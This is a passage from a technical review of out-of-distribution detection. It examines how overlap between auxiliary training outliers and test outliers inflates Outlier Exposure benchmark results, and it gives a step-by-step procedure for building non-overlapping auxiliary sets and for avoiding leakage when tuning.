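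Mukhoti and colleagues leave the score blank wherever the auxiliary set and the test set are the same. This is sensible in a benchmark, but their results therefore cannot show how much higher a network scores on outliers it has seen. The separation is also imperfect when CIFAR-10 is the auxiliary set, because Tiny ImageNet contains some images of CIFAR-10 classes. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet for their CIFAR-10 benchmark because of this overlap.

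### Removing the shared classes

A newer experiment on a different task includes the missing control. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) trained systems to find unexpected objects in photographs of roads. They asked ChatGPT for a list of objects unusual in a street scene and used an image generator to paint them into ordinary road photographs. Nobody had matched the list to the test sets, but 20 of its 90 classes also appeared in them.

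The researchers removed those 20 classes and trained again. For comparison, they removed 20 other classes that appear in none of the test sets, such as lamps and printers. The two reduced training sets were almost the same size, with 12,863 and 12,832 marked outliers, down from 15,604.

The table gives average precision (AP), which is higher when a system finds more of the outliers and lower when it raises false alarms or draws boxes badly. AUROC does not suit this task because ID objects and outliers appear in the same photograph.

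| System and test set | All 90 classes | Without 20 shared classes | Without 20 unrelated classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-DETR, RoadObstacle | 48.7 | 47.2 | 48.3 |
| DINO-DETR, RoadAnomaly | 26.0 | 25.8 | 25.9 |
| DINO-DETR, LostAndFound | 32.0 | 30.5 | 31.5 |
| Grounding DINO, RoadAnomaly | 29.3 | 28.4 | 27.7 |
| Grounding DINO, LostAndFound | 29.2 | 25.6 | 25.1 |

Removing the shared classes lowered DINO-DETR's scores by up to 1.1 points more than removing the unrelated ones. For Grounding DINO, removing the unrelated classes lowered scores more. On LostAndFound, its score fell 3.6 points when the shared classes were removed and 4.1 points when lamps and printers, which are unrelated, were removed. Without this control, the 3.6-point drop could easily be mistaken for a clear sign of leakage. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the losses come mainly from having less variety in training,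 and the comparison supports them.

Including outliers in training mattered far more than the choice of outliers. DINO-DETR trained without outliers scored 12.0, 2.4 and 5.2 on the three test sets.

This result is reassuring only about class overlap. The training outliers were synthetic and the test outliers were real, so the two groups shared no images or collection pipeline, and a system could not have gained from recognising the source. Both systems had also trained beforehand on large collections of labelled objects, which may have included some of the 20 shared classes. Chance variation between training runs could also produce differences of about one point.

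### Auxiliary images that resemble the test outliers

Two sets of outliers can be similar without sharing any known images or classes. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, argue that this similarity accounts for much of OE's success on small benchmarks.

They trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without OE and tested them on six outlier datasets. The auxiliary outliers were first 300,000 random images from a set researchers commonly use for OE. They then replaced these with YFCC15M, a large set of web photographs that, by their analysis, resembles the test outliers less. The table gives AUROC with the MSP score, averaged over five runs.

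| Test outliers | Ordinary training | OE with 300,000 random images | OE with YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 93.7% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Textures | 91.4% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| LSUN, cropped | 95.5% | 99.0% | 98.2% |
| LSUN, resized | 94.9% | 98.5% | 94.4% |
| iSUN | 94.3% | 98.6% | 94.5% |
| Places365 | 90.8% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| Average | 93.4% | 98.6% | 97.5% |

OE did worse than ordinary training on harder tests with much larger images, which covered classifiers for ImageNet-1K, bird species, cars and aircraft. The average AUROC was 82.7% with ordinary training, 78.9% for OE with Places photographs as auxiliary outliers, and 71.5% for OE with YFCC15M. The two OE averages seem to be wrong, since the ten individual results in the same table average 79.1% and 74.0%, but the corrected figures would not change the ranking.

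Wang, Vaze and Han attribute the contrast to how far the test outliers lie from the auxiliary set. They measured this distance in a network's feature space in two ways, using the average distance to the nearest auxiliary images and a statistical measure of the difference between two distributions. By both measures, OE performed worse when the distance was larger. On the small benchmarks, the images most similar to a test outlier usually came from the auxiliary set, but this was less consistent on the large ones.

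The pattern fits the theory, since Wang, Fang and colleagues' bound also gets looser as the auxiliary and real outliers move apart. But it is a correlation across datasets, and moving from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet also changes the image size, the number of classes, the network and the difficulty of the test outliers. Any of these could affect how well OE works. A direct test would change only the share of auxiliary images drawn from the test distribution.

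Detection could also be the cause of an outlier's closeness to the auxiliary set, rather than the result. Wang, Vaze and Han compared nearest neighbours using networks they had trained with OE, which teaches a network to respond similarly to all auxiliary outliers. If the network detects a new outlier by responding to it in the same way, that outlier will tend to land near the auxiliary set in feature space.

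Wang, Vaze and Han's own results also count against similarity as the main explanation on CIFAR-10. YFCC15M raised the average by 4.1 points, 80% of the gain from the 300,000 random images. They give Textures and Places365 as examples where the random images overlap enough with the test outliers to produce the gain, but YFCC15M did better on both. It fell behind mainly on resized LSUN and iSUN, where it barely improved on ordinary training. Resized LSUN has obvious artefacts, so this part of the difference may come more from image processing than from what the pictures show.

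With CIFAR-100 as ID data, OE raised the average over the same six test sets only from 78.7% to 79.6%. The score rose about ten points on house numbers and fell more than six on resized LSUN. Similarity between auxiliary and test images doesn't easily explain why one CIFAR classifier gained a lot and the other almost nothing.

At large scale, OE did worse on average, but not on every test. With Places photographs, it was slightly better than ordinary training at detecting new ImageNet classes, with 82.4% against 80.3% on the easier ones and 75.6% against 75.1% on the harder ones. Much of the loss came from the specialised classifiers. On the easier of two sets of unfamiliar bird species, for instance, AUROC fell from 88.3% to 79.2%, presumably because photographs of scenes teach a bird classifier little about other birds.

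The scores would still be valid even if similarity does explain most of OE's success. A developer who knows roughly what outliers a detector will encounter should choose auxiliary outliers that resemble them. But the scores mislead readers who use them to predict performance on outliers that look different from the auxiliary ones, and the results on birds and cars show how inaccurate such predictions can be.

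### Scene classes that the 2018 model could not detect

The paper that introduced OE contains an early example of such unevenness. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier on Places365 and used the full ImageNet collection, minus the images in ImageNet-1K, as auxiliary outliers. They tested the classifier on ImageNet-1K and on Places69, photographs of 69 scene classes that aren't in Places365.

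| Test outliers | AUROC without OE | AUROC with OE |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 63.0% | 86.5% |
| Places69 | 61.5% | 63.1% |

Outlier Exposure (OE) improved detection by 23.5 points on photographs from the same collection as the auxiliary set, but by only 1.6 points on new scenes. Without OE, the model performed about equally well on both test sets, so a difference in difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap.

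Source overlap is one possible explanation. The auxiliary and test photographs both came through ImageNet's pipeline and the ID photographs did not, so any trace of that pipeline would have helped the network detect the test outliers. Another possible explanation, and a less troubling one, is the content of the photographs. Most ImageNet photographs show objects, while both Places sets show scenes. A network that learns to treat pictures of objects as outliers has learned a real difference in content, but this would not help it tell one kind of scene from another.

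Testing on object photographs from a collection other than ImageNet would help to tell these explanations apart. Content would be the likelier cause if the gain were still above 20 points, and the source would be if most of the gain disappeared. The networks used are outdated, but the result still shows that an average over outlier datasets can hide large differences between them.

### OpenOOD before and after its correction

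The first version of OpenOOD seems to offer a natural experiment, because its successor fixed a known overlap between training and test outliers. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used the entire Tiny ImageNet training set as auxiliary outliers for its CIFAR benchmarks, and Tiny ImageNet was also one of the two near-OOD test sets. The training and test images were separate, but they came from the same source and the same 200 classes. Zhang and colleagues later wrote that such overlap "silently turned OOD detection into a trivial supervised classification problem".

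One would expect OE to have done extremely well in the first version and worse after the correction. The opposite happened.

| Benchmark | MSP, version 1 | OE, version 1 | MSP, version 1.5 | OE, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 86.9% | 76.4% | 88.0% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 89.6% | 75.2% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 80.1% | 63.7% | 80.3% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 77.6% | 71.0% | 77.8% | 81.4% |
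| ImageNet-200, near-OOD | – | – | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| ImageNet-200, far-OOD | – | – | 90.1% | 89.0% |

The likely reason is a second kind of overlap, between the auxiliary outliers and the ID data. Tiny ImageNet contains images of CIFAR classes. Yang and colleagues removed them from the test set (1,207 images for CIFAR-10 and 2,502 for CIFAR-100) but left them in the training set, which they acknowledged was "not purely OOD". OE therefore trained the network to be unsure about some of the classes it was supposed to recognise. With OE, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 51.4%, compared with 77.1% for the ordinary network. In version 1.5, where the auxiliary set leaves out classes related to CIFAR, accuracy with OE was 76.8%.

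So a low score doesn't prove that a benchmark is free of leakage. In this case, one mistake with the auxiliary set may have hidden the effect of another.

The UDG method gives better evidence, because it tries to filter ID images out of the auxiliary set before using it. On CIFAR-10 near-OOD, the group that includes Tiny ImageNet, its lead over MSP shrank from 5.0 points in the first version to 1.9 in version 1.5. On far-OOD, which contains no ImageNet photographs, the lead changed little, from 3.8 points to 3.3. We would expect this pattern if the overlap had helped UDG. But on CIFAR-100 near-OOD, UDG trailed MSP by 4.3 points in the first version and only 2.3 in version 1.5, which is evidence against that explanation.

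The two versions differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to settle the question. Besides replacing the auxiliary set, Zhang and colleagues held back 20 Tiny ImageNet classes for validation, which changed the near-OOD test set. They replaced a set of clothing images in the far-OOD group with images of house numbers. They also averaged three training runs, whereas Yang and colleagues ran each method once. Any of these changes could move a score by a point or two.

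### What remains after the classes are separated

In version 1.5, which has no class overlap, OE still scores well above MSP on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On far-OOD images of digits, textures and scenes, the gains are 5.3 points for CIFAR-10 and 3.7 for CIFAR-100. None of these images come from the ImageNet collection used for the auxiliary outliers. The gains are good evidence that OE helps with unfamiliar outliers, although the CIFAR-100 figure varied by about 1.5 points between runs.

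The near-OOD result on CIFAR-100 is harder to interpret. OE gained 8.0 points there, more than twice its gain on far-OOD, even though near-OOD is supposed to be the harder problem. The near-OOD test sets are CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and Tiny ImageNet comes from the same source as the auxiliary set.

OE's average of 88.3% could come from very different pairs of scores. If OE scored 88.3% on both datasets, it would have become better at detecting new classes in general. If it scored 80.3% on CIFAR-10, the same as the MSP average for the group, and 96.3% on Tiny ImageNet, the entire gain would come from the dataset with the familiar source. That would strongly suggest that source overlap raised the average. The paper reports only the average, but the project's online spreadsheet lists the score for each dataset.

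When CIFAR-10 is the ID data, the near-OOD average rules out such an extreme split. OE averaged 94.8% on near-OOD, so it must have scored at least 89.6% on CIFAR-100, even if it scored 100% on Tiny ImageNet. That is above MSP's near-OOD average of 88.0%.

A shared source apparently does not help every method. Three other methods that train on outliers, UDG, MCD and MixOE, scored 78.0%, 77.1% and 81.0% on CIFAR-100 near-OOD, compared with 80.3% for MSP. Their averages should have been higher if Tiny ImageNet had become trivial for them, unless their CIFAR-10 scores fell sharply.

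In the ImageNet-200 benchmark, the ID data are 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes and the auxiliary outliers are the other 800. Both come from the same pipeline, so a network cannot use traces of it to tell them apart during training. OE's advantage over MSP shrinks to 1.5 points on near-OOD, and OE falls 1.1 points behind on far-OOD. This is consistent with source cues contributing to the larger gains on CIFAR, but also with OE working less well on more varied ID classes, as Wang, Vaze and Han's large-scale results suggest.

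## Building an auxiliary set that does not overlap the test sets

A benchmark usually fixes its test outliers in advance, so a developer who wants to keep them out of training has to filter the auxiliary set. The mildest procedure deletes only the images that appear in both sets. Stricter ones delete every image whose class appears among the test outliers, or every dataset of the same general kind as the test data. Stricter deletion makes it more credible that the test outliers are new to the detector, but it leaves less training data, and the remaining data is less similar to the test outliers.

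### Removing shared images

In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues built their auxiliary outlier sets by removing individual images from larger datasets. For their CIFAR classifiers, they used 80 Million Tiny Images without the CIFAR images. For their Tiny ImageNet and Places365 classifiers, they used ImageNet-22K without the images that also belong to ImageNet-1K.

Deleting the CIFAR images is easy to program. For example, pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.tinyimages*, part of a software library for OOD detection, picks images from the collection at random by their number. If the user chooses to exclude CIFAR, the code checks each number against a record of CIFAR images and picks again if it finds a match.

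A lookup like this removes only the images on the record. It would miss another copy of the same photograph under a different number, as well as every other photograph of the same subject. For example, CIFAR-100 has 600 pictures of leopards. Deleting them leaves any other leopard pictures in the collection, so a CIFAR-10 network tested on CIFAR-100 may already have trained on leopards as outliers.

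Another reason related categories remain in ImageNet-22K is that it includes general categories as well as specific ones. ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from the general to the specific. Photographs filed under "dog" can show the same breeds that ImageNet-1K lists separately.

The 2018 recipe would not keep training and test outliers separate on OpenOOD v1.5, a newer benchmark that tests ImageNet-1K classifiers on SSB-hard. SSB-hard's 980 categories come from the full ImageNet collection, and deleting the ImageNet-1K images removes none of them. A developer who followed the recipe would train on all 980 test classes, and quite possibly on many of the 49,000 test images.

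This kind of overlap can be hard to spot from dataset names. In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) criticise an earlier experiment that used ImageNet as the training outliers and then tested on bird species and on Stanford Dogs, which consists of ImageNet photographs of dog breeds.

### The replacement for 80 Million Tiny Images

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it in 2020 because it contained derogatory labels and offensive pictures. Many later experiments use a much smaller extract called 300K Random Images. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2019), in *outlier exposure*, the code repository for their method, list what they removed from it:

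- images that belong to CIFAR classes
- images that belong to Places or LSUN classes
- images with "divisive metadata"

This filter is stricter than the one from 2018 because it targets whole classes, not just the CIFAR images. It guards against class overlap when the test outliers come from CIFAR, Places365 or LSUN. The list doesn't include Textures, Tiny ImageNet or house numbers, so a developer who tests on those has to check them separately. The repository doesn't document how its creators decided which class an image belongs to. If they relied on the collection's labels, the filter will have missed mislabelled images.

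Wang, Vaze and Han named Places365 as one of the test sets that the 300,000 images resemble. If the filter worked, that resemblance cannot come from shared classes.

Two papers that report training on "Tiny Images" may therefore have used sets that differ greatly in size and filtering. pytorch-ood stores a checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) for the 300,000-image file, so users can confirm that they have the same version.

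### Removing shared classes

Zhang and colleagues built the auxiliary set for the CIFAR benchmarks in OpenOOD v1.5 by removing classes from the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K. They took out the 200 classes that make up Tiny ImageNet, which is one of the test sets, and then 203 more that are related in WordNet to CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 classes. They named the remaining set of 597 classes TIN-597.

Comparing class names would have missed some overlapping classes. ImageNet-1K has no class called simply "apple", but it has one called "Granny Smith". A filter that follows WordNet's hierarchy finds it because WordNet files it under apples.

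Both CIFAR benchmarks need the same 203 removals, but for different reasons. When CIFAR-10 is the ID data, CIFAR-100 is a test set, so an auxiliary photograph of an apple exposes the network to a test class during training. When CIFAR-100 is the ID data, the same photograph trains the network to be unsure about a class it should recognise.

How broadly to define "related" is a matter of judgement. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues ask whether a model trained to recognise cats should flag a leopard as an outlier or recognise it as a kind of cat. An auxiliary set for CIFAR-10 can avoid the question by leaving leopards out. Using WordNet won't identify every awkward case, though, because it groups things by meaning rather than appearance. It puts sharks with fish and dolphins with mammals, even though they can look similar in an image 32 pixels wide.

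Places365 needs a separate check. Zhang and colleagues state that the 597 classes overlap with none of the test categories, but the removals they describe target only Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR. ImageNet-1K and Places365 both have classes for places, such as restaurants and libraries. If any of these are still in TIN-597, they would affect Places365, one of the four far-OOD test sets.

The auxiliary set for ImageNet-200 took much less work. Zhang and colleagues used the other 800 ImageNet-1K classes without any filtering, because ImageNet-200 has the same test outliers as the larger ImageNet-1K benchmark. A valid test outlier for that benchmark can't belong to any of the 1,000 classes, so it can't belong to the 800 either. The auxiliary and test sets could still overlap if objects from those 800 classes got into the test sets by mistake.

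The ImageNet-1K benchmark has no classes left over to use in this way, and OpenOOD v1.5 offers no auxiliary set for it. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons: images that don't overlap with the test outliers are hard to find, and no method that trains on outliers had succeeded on ImageNet-1K. According to the *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, OE's inventors could not get it to work on ImageNet-1K with 224×224-pixel images, although it worked on the smaller images of Tiny ImageNet.

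A clean auxiliary set for ImageNet-1K is probably possible. Someone could take ImageNet-22K, remove the 1,000 ID classes and the 980 SSB-hard classes along with their relatives in WordNet, and still have thousands of classes. The other test sets make this harder. They include plant photographs from iNaturalist, and OpenImage-O, a varied selection from Open Images that has no short list of classes to remove. Nobody had much reason to build a clean set because there was no working method to try on it.

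### Removing whole groups

Lunardi and colleagues went further in their time-series benchmark. They used 158 datasets from two public archives: UCR, where each example is a single signal, and UEA, where each example is several signals recorded together. They used each dataset in turn as the ID data and all the others in its archive as outliers.

They sorted the datasets into types, such as heart signals, audio and human activity. Outliers of the same type as the ID data are near-OOD, and all others are far-OOD. If the test outliers are near-OOD, the auxiliary set may contain only far-OOD outliers, and vice versa.

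Different dataset names don't guarantee separate data. The UCR archive lists CricketX, CricketY and CricketZ as three datasets of human activity. Each has 390 training and 390 test examples, all 300 steps long, in 12 classes. The names and identical sizes suggest they hold the x, y and z readings from one set of recorded gestures. If so, training a detector on CricketX and testing it on CricketY would use the same movements twice, and a check of dataset names would not catch the overlap.

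Worms and WormsTwoClass also appear to be related. Both have 181 training and 77 test examples that are 900 steps long, so they probably differ only in their labels.

The group rule handles these families well. All three Cricket datasets have the same type, so when some other dataset is the ID data, they are either all near or all far. One of them can never be in the auxiliary set while another is in the test set.

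But the rule can put datasets closely related to the ID dataset in the auxiliary set. When CricketX is the ID dataset and the test outliers are far, the auxiliary set consists of near datasets, which include CricketY and CricketZ. The network then learns to treat other readings of the same gestures as outliers. A developer who adopts this rule should first remove such related datasets.

Lunardi and colleagues tested their own method, HyperTF, with and without auxiliary data. HyperTF flags a signal whose internal features lie far from those of the ID training data. They also tried it with MixOE, which blends ID examples with auxiliary outliers to widen the range of training examples. The table gives FPR95, here the share of outliers the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID data.

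| Archive and test outliers | No auxiliary data | Auxiliary data | Auxiliary data with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCR, near-OOD | 12.91% | 12.56% | 12.54% |
| UCR, far-OOD | 2.12% | 1.90% | 1.92% |
| UEA, near-OOD | 6.05% | 4.94% | 4.88% |
| UEA, far-OOD | 3.30% | 4.21% | 3.03% |

Auxiliary data from other types helped the detector identify near outliers. On UEA, the share of near outliers it missed fell by almost a fifth, which is good evidence of transfer because it had not trained on any outliers of that type.

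On far outliers in UEA, auxiliary data made detection worse. Lunardi and colleagues point out that the near auxiliary sets are smaller and less varied, since they contain only one type of signal. Mixing more than made up for the loss. The damage was concentrated in the smaller types, whose combined FPR95 rose from 1.32% to 5.55%, while FPR95 fell slightly for each of the five largest types.

Standard OE did badly under the same rule. With the MSP score, it accepted 76.1% of the near outliers in UEA, while an ordinary classifier with no auxiliary data accepted 62.5%. MSP is a poor score for these signals even without OE, so this result is weak evidence about OE with a better score. The benchmark also has no run with overlapping outliers, so we can't use it to measure how much the strict rule lowered the results.

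### Splitting rare skin conditions by role

Specialised users often have no suitable outside collection, but they may have rare cases of their own. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) divided such cases between training and testing. Their data covered 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, and each case had up to six photographs of a patient's skin. The 26 conditions with at least 100 cases became the ID classes, and the other 199, some with a single case, became the outliers.

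Each of these rare conditions got exactly one role.

| Role of the outliers | Conditions | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 68 | 1,111 |
| Validation | 66 | 1,082 |
| Test | 65 | 937 |

No patient appears in more than one of the three sets. This matters because two photographs of the same person can share skin, lighting and background even if they show different conditions. Guha Roy and colleagues also gave the sets similar numbers of conditions and cases, and similar mixes of skin types and medical risk. Otherwise, one set could be easier than another for reasons unrelated to the detector.

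They then compared several ways to use the 68 training conditions. All the networks started from the same model, pretrained on a large set of ordinary photographs. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Method | AUROC on the 65 test conditions | Accuracy on ID conditions |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, no training outliers | 72.1% | 69.1% |
| OE with MSP | 72.9% | 68.2% |
| One extra "outlier" class | 75.6% | 72.8% |
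| One extra class for each training condition | 78.3% | 75.6% |
| The same, plus a loss for telling ID from outlier | 79.4% | 74.0% |

The last two methods have 68 outlier outputs, none of which is the correct class for a test outlier. The detector adds up their probabilities to get the outlier score, so a new condition can score high if it looks a little like several rare conditions in the training set. The extra loss in the last row trains this total directly. Its gain of 1.1 points is about as large as the variation between runs, so the evidence that the loss helps is weak. The gain over OE from using separate outlier classes is much larger.

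Splitting the cases at random, rather than by condition, would have put many conditions in both the training and test sets. The 68 outputs would then have been correct labels for many test cases, and the comparison would have favoured methods that memorise rare conditions.

The separation covers only the labelled outliers. For other experiments, Guha Roy and colleagues pretrained networks on 271,433 additional skin images without condition labels, which could show any of the test conditions.

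### Holding out species and car models

Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues made test outliers by withholding some classes from each of four datasets, which cover birds, butterflies, cars and aircraft. A classifier trained on 200 bird classes, for example, has to flag birds from the 55 withheld classes, which are its fine-grained outliers. It is also tested on coarse outliers from the other three datasets.

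| Dataset | ID classes | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 90 | 10 |
| Cars | 150 | 46 |
| Butterflies | 150 | 50 |
| Birds | 200 | 55 |

The auxiliary outliers came from WebVision, a collection of photographs that its creators found by searching the web for the names of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues used WordNet to remove everything related to aircraft, cars, butterflies or birds, which took out 491,000 images and left 1.95 million. They wanted to "avoid arguments of 'cheating'". Removing all birds is much stricter than removing only the 55 held-out classes. Some birds may still remain, because a web search for a tree can return a picture that also has a bird in it.

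They drew three random splits of each dataset. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, MSP detected 29.9% of the held-out aircraft in one split, 15.9% in another and 18.5% in the third. The difference between splits was far larger than the difference between MSP and OE on any one of them, so one split isn't enough, and researchers who compare methods should use the same splits for all of them.

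MixOE, which Lunardi and colleagues later borrowed, comes from this paper. It combines an ID image with an auxiliary outlier, either by blending the pixels or by pasting a piece of one into the other. If the ID image has weight $\lambda$ in the mixture and its correct class is $y$, the training target is

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{U},$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution over the ID classes. (This $\lambda$ is not the weight in the OE objective.) With 200 bird classes, an image that is half bird and half outlier gets a target of 50.25% for the correct class and 0.25% for each of the others. Confidence should then fall gradually as images become less like the ID data.

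The next table compares OE and the cut-and-paste version of MixOE with MSP. It shows how much each method changed the share of outliers detected, in percentage points averaged over the three splits.

| ID data | OE, coarse outliers | OE, held-out classes | MixOE, coarse outliers | MixOE, held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | +27.6 | −1.3 | +28.0 | +8.0 |
| Cars | +12.5 | −3.6 | +12.5 | +12.8 |
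| Butterflies | +4.9 | −1.8 | +5.4 | +7.4 |
| Birds | +29.3 | −1.0 | +23.2 | +4.3 |

OE caught many more coarse outliers, even though the filter had removed images of those kinds from the auxiliary set. It did not improve detection of the held-out classes. When Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues plotted the features of an ordinary network, the auxiliary images surrounded the coarse outliers but missed much of the area where the held-out classes lie, close to the ID classes or even among them. Mixing fills in some of that area without using any images of the held-out classes.

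### When a shared source can still raise the score

Removing classes does not remove traces of how a collection was made, such as those that TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet may share. Whether such a trace can raise the score also depends on the source of the ID data.

| ID data and test outliers | ID source | Auxiliary source | Test source | Effect of learning the auxiliary source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
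| CIFAR-10, tested on Tiny ImageNet | 80 Million Tiny Images | ImageNet | ImageNet | Helps |
| CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | ImageNet | 80 Million Tiny Images | Hurts |
| ImageNet-200, tested on SSB-hard | ImageNet | ImageNet | ImageNet | None |
| Common skin conditions, tested on rare ones | Clinics | Same clinics | Same clinics | None |
| Birds, tested on held-out birds | Bird dataset | WebVision | Bird dataset | Hurts |

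The trace inflates the result only when the auxiliary set and the test outliers have it and the ID data do not. If all three come from one source, the network has no trace to learn from. The skin dataset might be an exception if some rare conditions came mostly from one clinic. If the test outliers share a source with the ID data, a detector that relies on the trace will misclassify them as ID. This could partly explain why OE did slightly worse than MSP on held-out birds and cars, although the difference in content is at least as plausible an explanation.

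In every near-OOD group, Zhang and colleagues included a test set from the same source as the ID data to keep differences in image style small. This also provides a check on source overlap. When CIFAR-10 is the ID set, recognising ImageNet photographs could explain a gain on Tiny ImageNet but not on CIFAR-100.

### What strict separation costs

The most obvious drawback of removing overlap is a smaller auxiliary set. Filtering removed a quarter of the 800 classes that TIN-597 started with and a fifth of the WebVision images. These losses probably did little harm by themselves. MixOE trained on at most 70,000 images, so the remaining 1.95 million WebVision images were more than enough.

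The size of the auxiliary set matters more when outliers are scarce. In the dermatology benchmark, only 1,111 of the 3,130 outlier cases were available for training because the rest were used for validation and testing. Moving another 68 conditions into training might have taught the network more, but the test would have had fewer conditions and a less reliable result.

Strict filtering can also remove relevant outliers. When Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues removed all birds from WebVision, they lost species that were neither ID classes nor test outliers. A classifier of North American birds could have learned something about unfamiliar birds from penguins, for instance, without seeing a test class. A milder filter would have removed only the ID and held-out species and their close relatives. The researchers did not test such a filter, so it's unclear from the paper how much of OE's failure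 on held-out classes was due to the strict one.

The dermatology results suggest that closely related outliers can help even when they share no classes with the test set. Other rare skin conditions are about as relevant as auxiliary outliers can be, and the best method gained 7.3 points over MSP by training on them. OE gained only 0.8 points from the same cases, so the benefit also depends on how well the method uses the outliers.

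Strict separation can also make the test harder than real use. Guha Roy and colleagues warn that their benchmark may underestimate performance in practice, because a deployed system will have seen some of the rare conditions it encounters during training. The time-series rule has a similar effect. A hospital that monitors heart signals would probably collect unusual heart signals as its example outliers, but the rule forbids using them when the test outliers are heart signals.

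The remedy is to measure and report the two situations separately. Suppose a skin classifier has an AUROC of 79% on conditions absent from its training and 90% on new cases of conditions it trained on. If 60% of the outliers in a clinic belonged to conditions it trained on, the overall AUROC would be 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 79 = 85.6%. These figures are invented, but a clinic could calculate the same thing with its own. It would need to hold back some cases of the training conditions, which is impossible for conditions with only one case.

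For most comparisons between methods, removing the test outliers' classes from the auxiliary set is the sensible minimum. A detector is supposed to recognise kinds of outlier it wasn't trained on, and removing only duplicate images can't test that. Removing whole groups of related data is a harder test, which shows whether training on one kind of outlier helps with a very different kind. It suits data like the time-series archives, where so many datasets are related that a list of classes would miss most of the overlap.

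### A procedure for building the set

1. **List the test outliers.** Write down every test dataset, its classes and the collection it came from. Trace each one back to the original source, since a dataset with its own name may be a subset of another or a different reading of the same recordings.

2. **Decide what should be new in the test.** If the claim is that the detector recognises new classes, remove the test classes from training. If the claim is that it recognises new kinds of data, remove the whole group.

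3. **Choose a candidate collection.** Prefer one from a different source than the test outliers. If that isn't possible, take the ID data, the auxiliary outliers and the test outliers all from one source.

4. **Remove the ID classes and their relatives.** Otherwise training will make the network unsure about inputs it should recognise.

5. **Remove the test classes.** Use WordNet or a similar hierarchy, and search in both directions. More specific categories belong to the test class, and more general ones may contain pictures of it. For test sets without a class list, look through the images and write one.

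6. **Remove duplicate images.** Delete every image on a known list of shared items, then search for copies that the list misses.

7. **Inspect a random sample by eye.** Labels from web searches are often wrong, and a photograph can show a test class in the background. Estimate from the sample how much overlap remains.

8. **If the outliers come from a single pool, assign whole classes to roles.** Keep each patient, device or recording session in one role, and balance the roles by size and difficulty. Set aside separate classes for validation at this stage. Repeat the split at random several times if there are enough classes.

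9. **Include a test set that shares its source with the ID data.** A gain on that set cannot come from recognising where the auxiliary images were collected.

10. **Save the result.** Keep the final list of classes and files, the number of items removed at each step and a checksum, so that others can train on exactly the same set.

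## Choosing outliers for tuning

Even with a clean auxiliary set, a developer can leak the test outliers by using them to choose hyperparameters or a checkpoint. Leakage can also happen across a field, when researchers try many ideas on the same few test sets and publish the ones that work there.

Suppose twenty checkpoints are equally good at detecting outliers in general, but each one's AUROC on a given test set has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the twenty will then score about 1.9 points too high on average. Adding more images of the same kind reduces only part of this error, because the rest comes from which kinds of outlier the test set contains. *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) studied the effect of that selection by repeatedly choosing some classes of a dataset to serve as outliers. Several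 of the methods it compared had a high chance of ranking first.

### Tuning on each test set

ODIN has two settings. The temperature $T$ divides the logits $z_i$ before the softmax, and $\varepsilon$ is the amount by which ODIN changes each pixel:

$$S_i(x;T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}, \qquad \tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S_{\hat{y}}(x;T)\big).$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class. The change shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability. This probability tends to rise more for ID images than for outliers.

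Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each test outlier dataset to choose these settings. They tried 10 temperatures and 21 values of $\varepsilon$, kept the pair with the lowest FPR95, and reported the score on the dataset's remaining images. The tuning and test images therefore had the same source and the same kinds of content. As *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out, this procedure gives a separate $\varepsilon$ for every outlier dataset. Developers can't tune a deployed detector this way because they don't know in advance which outliers it will receive.

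In an appendix, Liang and colleagues also tuned ODIN on one outlier dataset and tested it on others. The table averages their results for two CIFAR-10 networks over five sets of photographs: cropped and resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, and resized iSUN. The figures are FPR95, here the share of outliers the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID images.

| Outliers used to tune ODIN | DenseNet | Wide ResNet |
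|---|---|---|
| ODIN not used (MSP) | 37.1% | 39.0% |
| Each test set's own images | 6.2% | 21.9% |
| iSUN | 7.3% | 23.6% |
| Cropped LSUN | 10.5% | 27.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 7.3% | 25.2% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the choice of tuning outliers appears unimportant. The table supports this for most choices. Tuning on each test set's own images instead of iSUN lowered FPR95 by only one or two points, far less than ODIN's lead over MSP. But with DenseNet, tuning on cropped LSUN doubled the share of resized Tiny ImageNet images that ODIN accepted, from 7.5% to 14.9%. This is also a fairly easy test of the conclusion, because several of the sets show scenes and several were resized the same way.

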